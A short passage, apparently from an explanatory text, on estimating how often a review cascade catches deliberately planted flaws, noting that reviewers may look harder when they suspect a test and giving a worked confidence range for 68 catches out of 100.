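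The measured catch rate would probably be somewhat too high, since reviewers may look harder when they suspect a test. It would also be imprecise unless the company planted many flaws. If the cascade caught 68 out of 100 planted flaws, the true rate could plausibly be from 58% to 76%.
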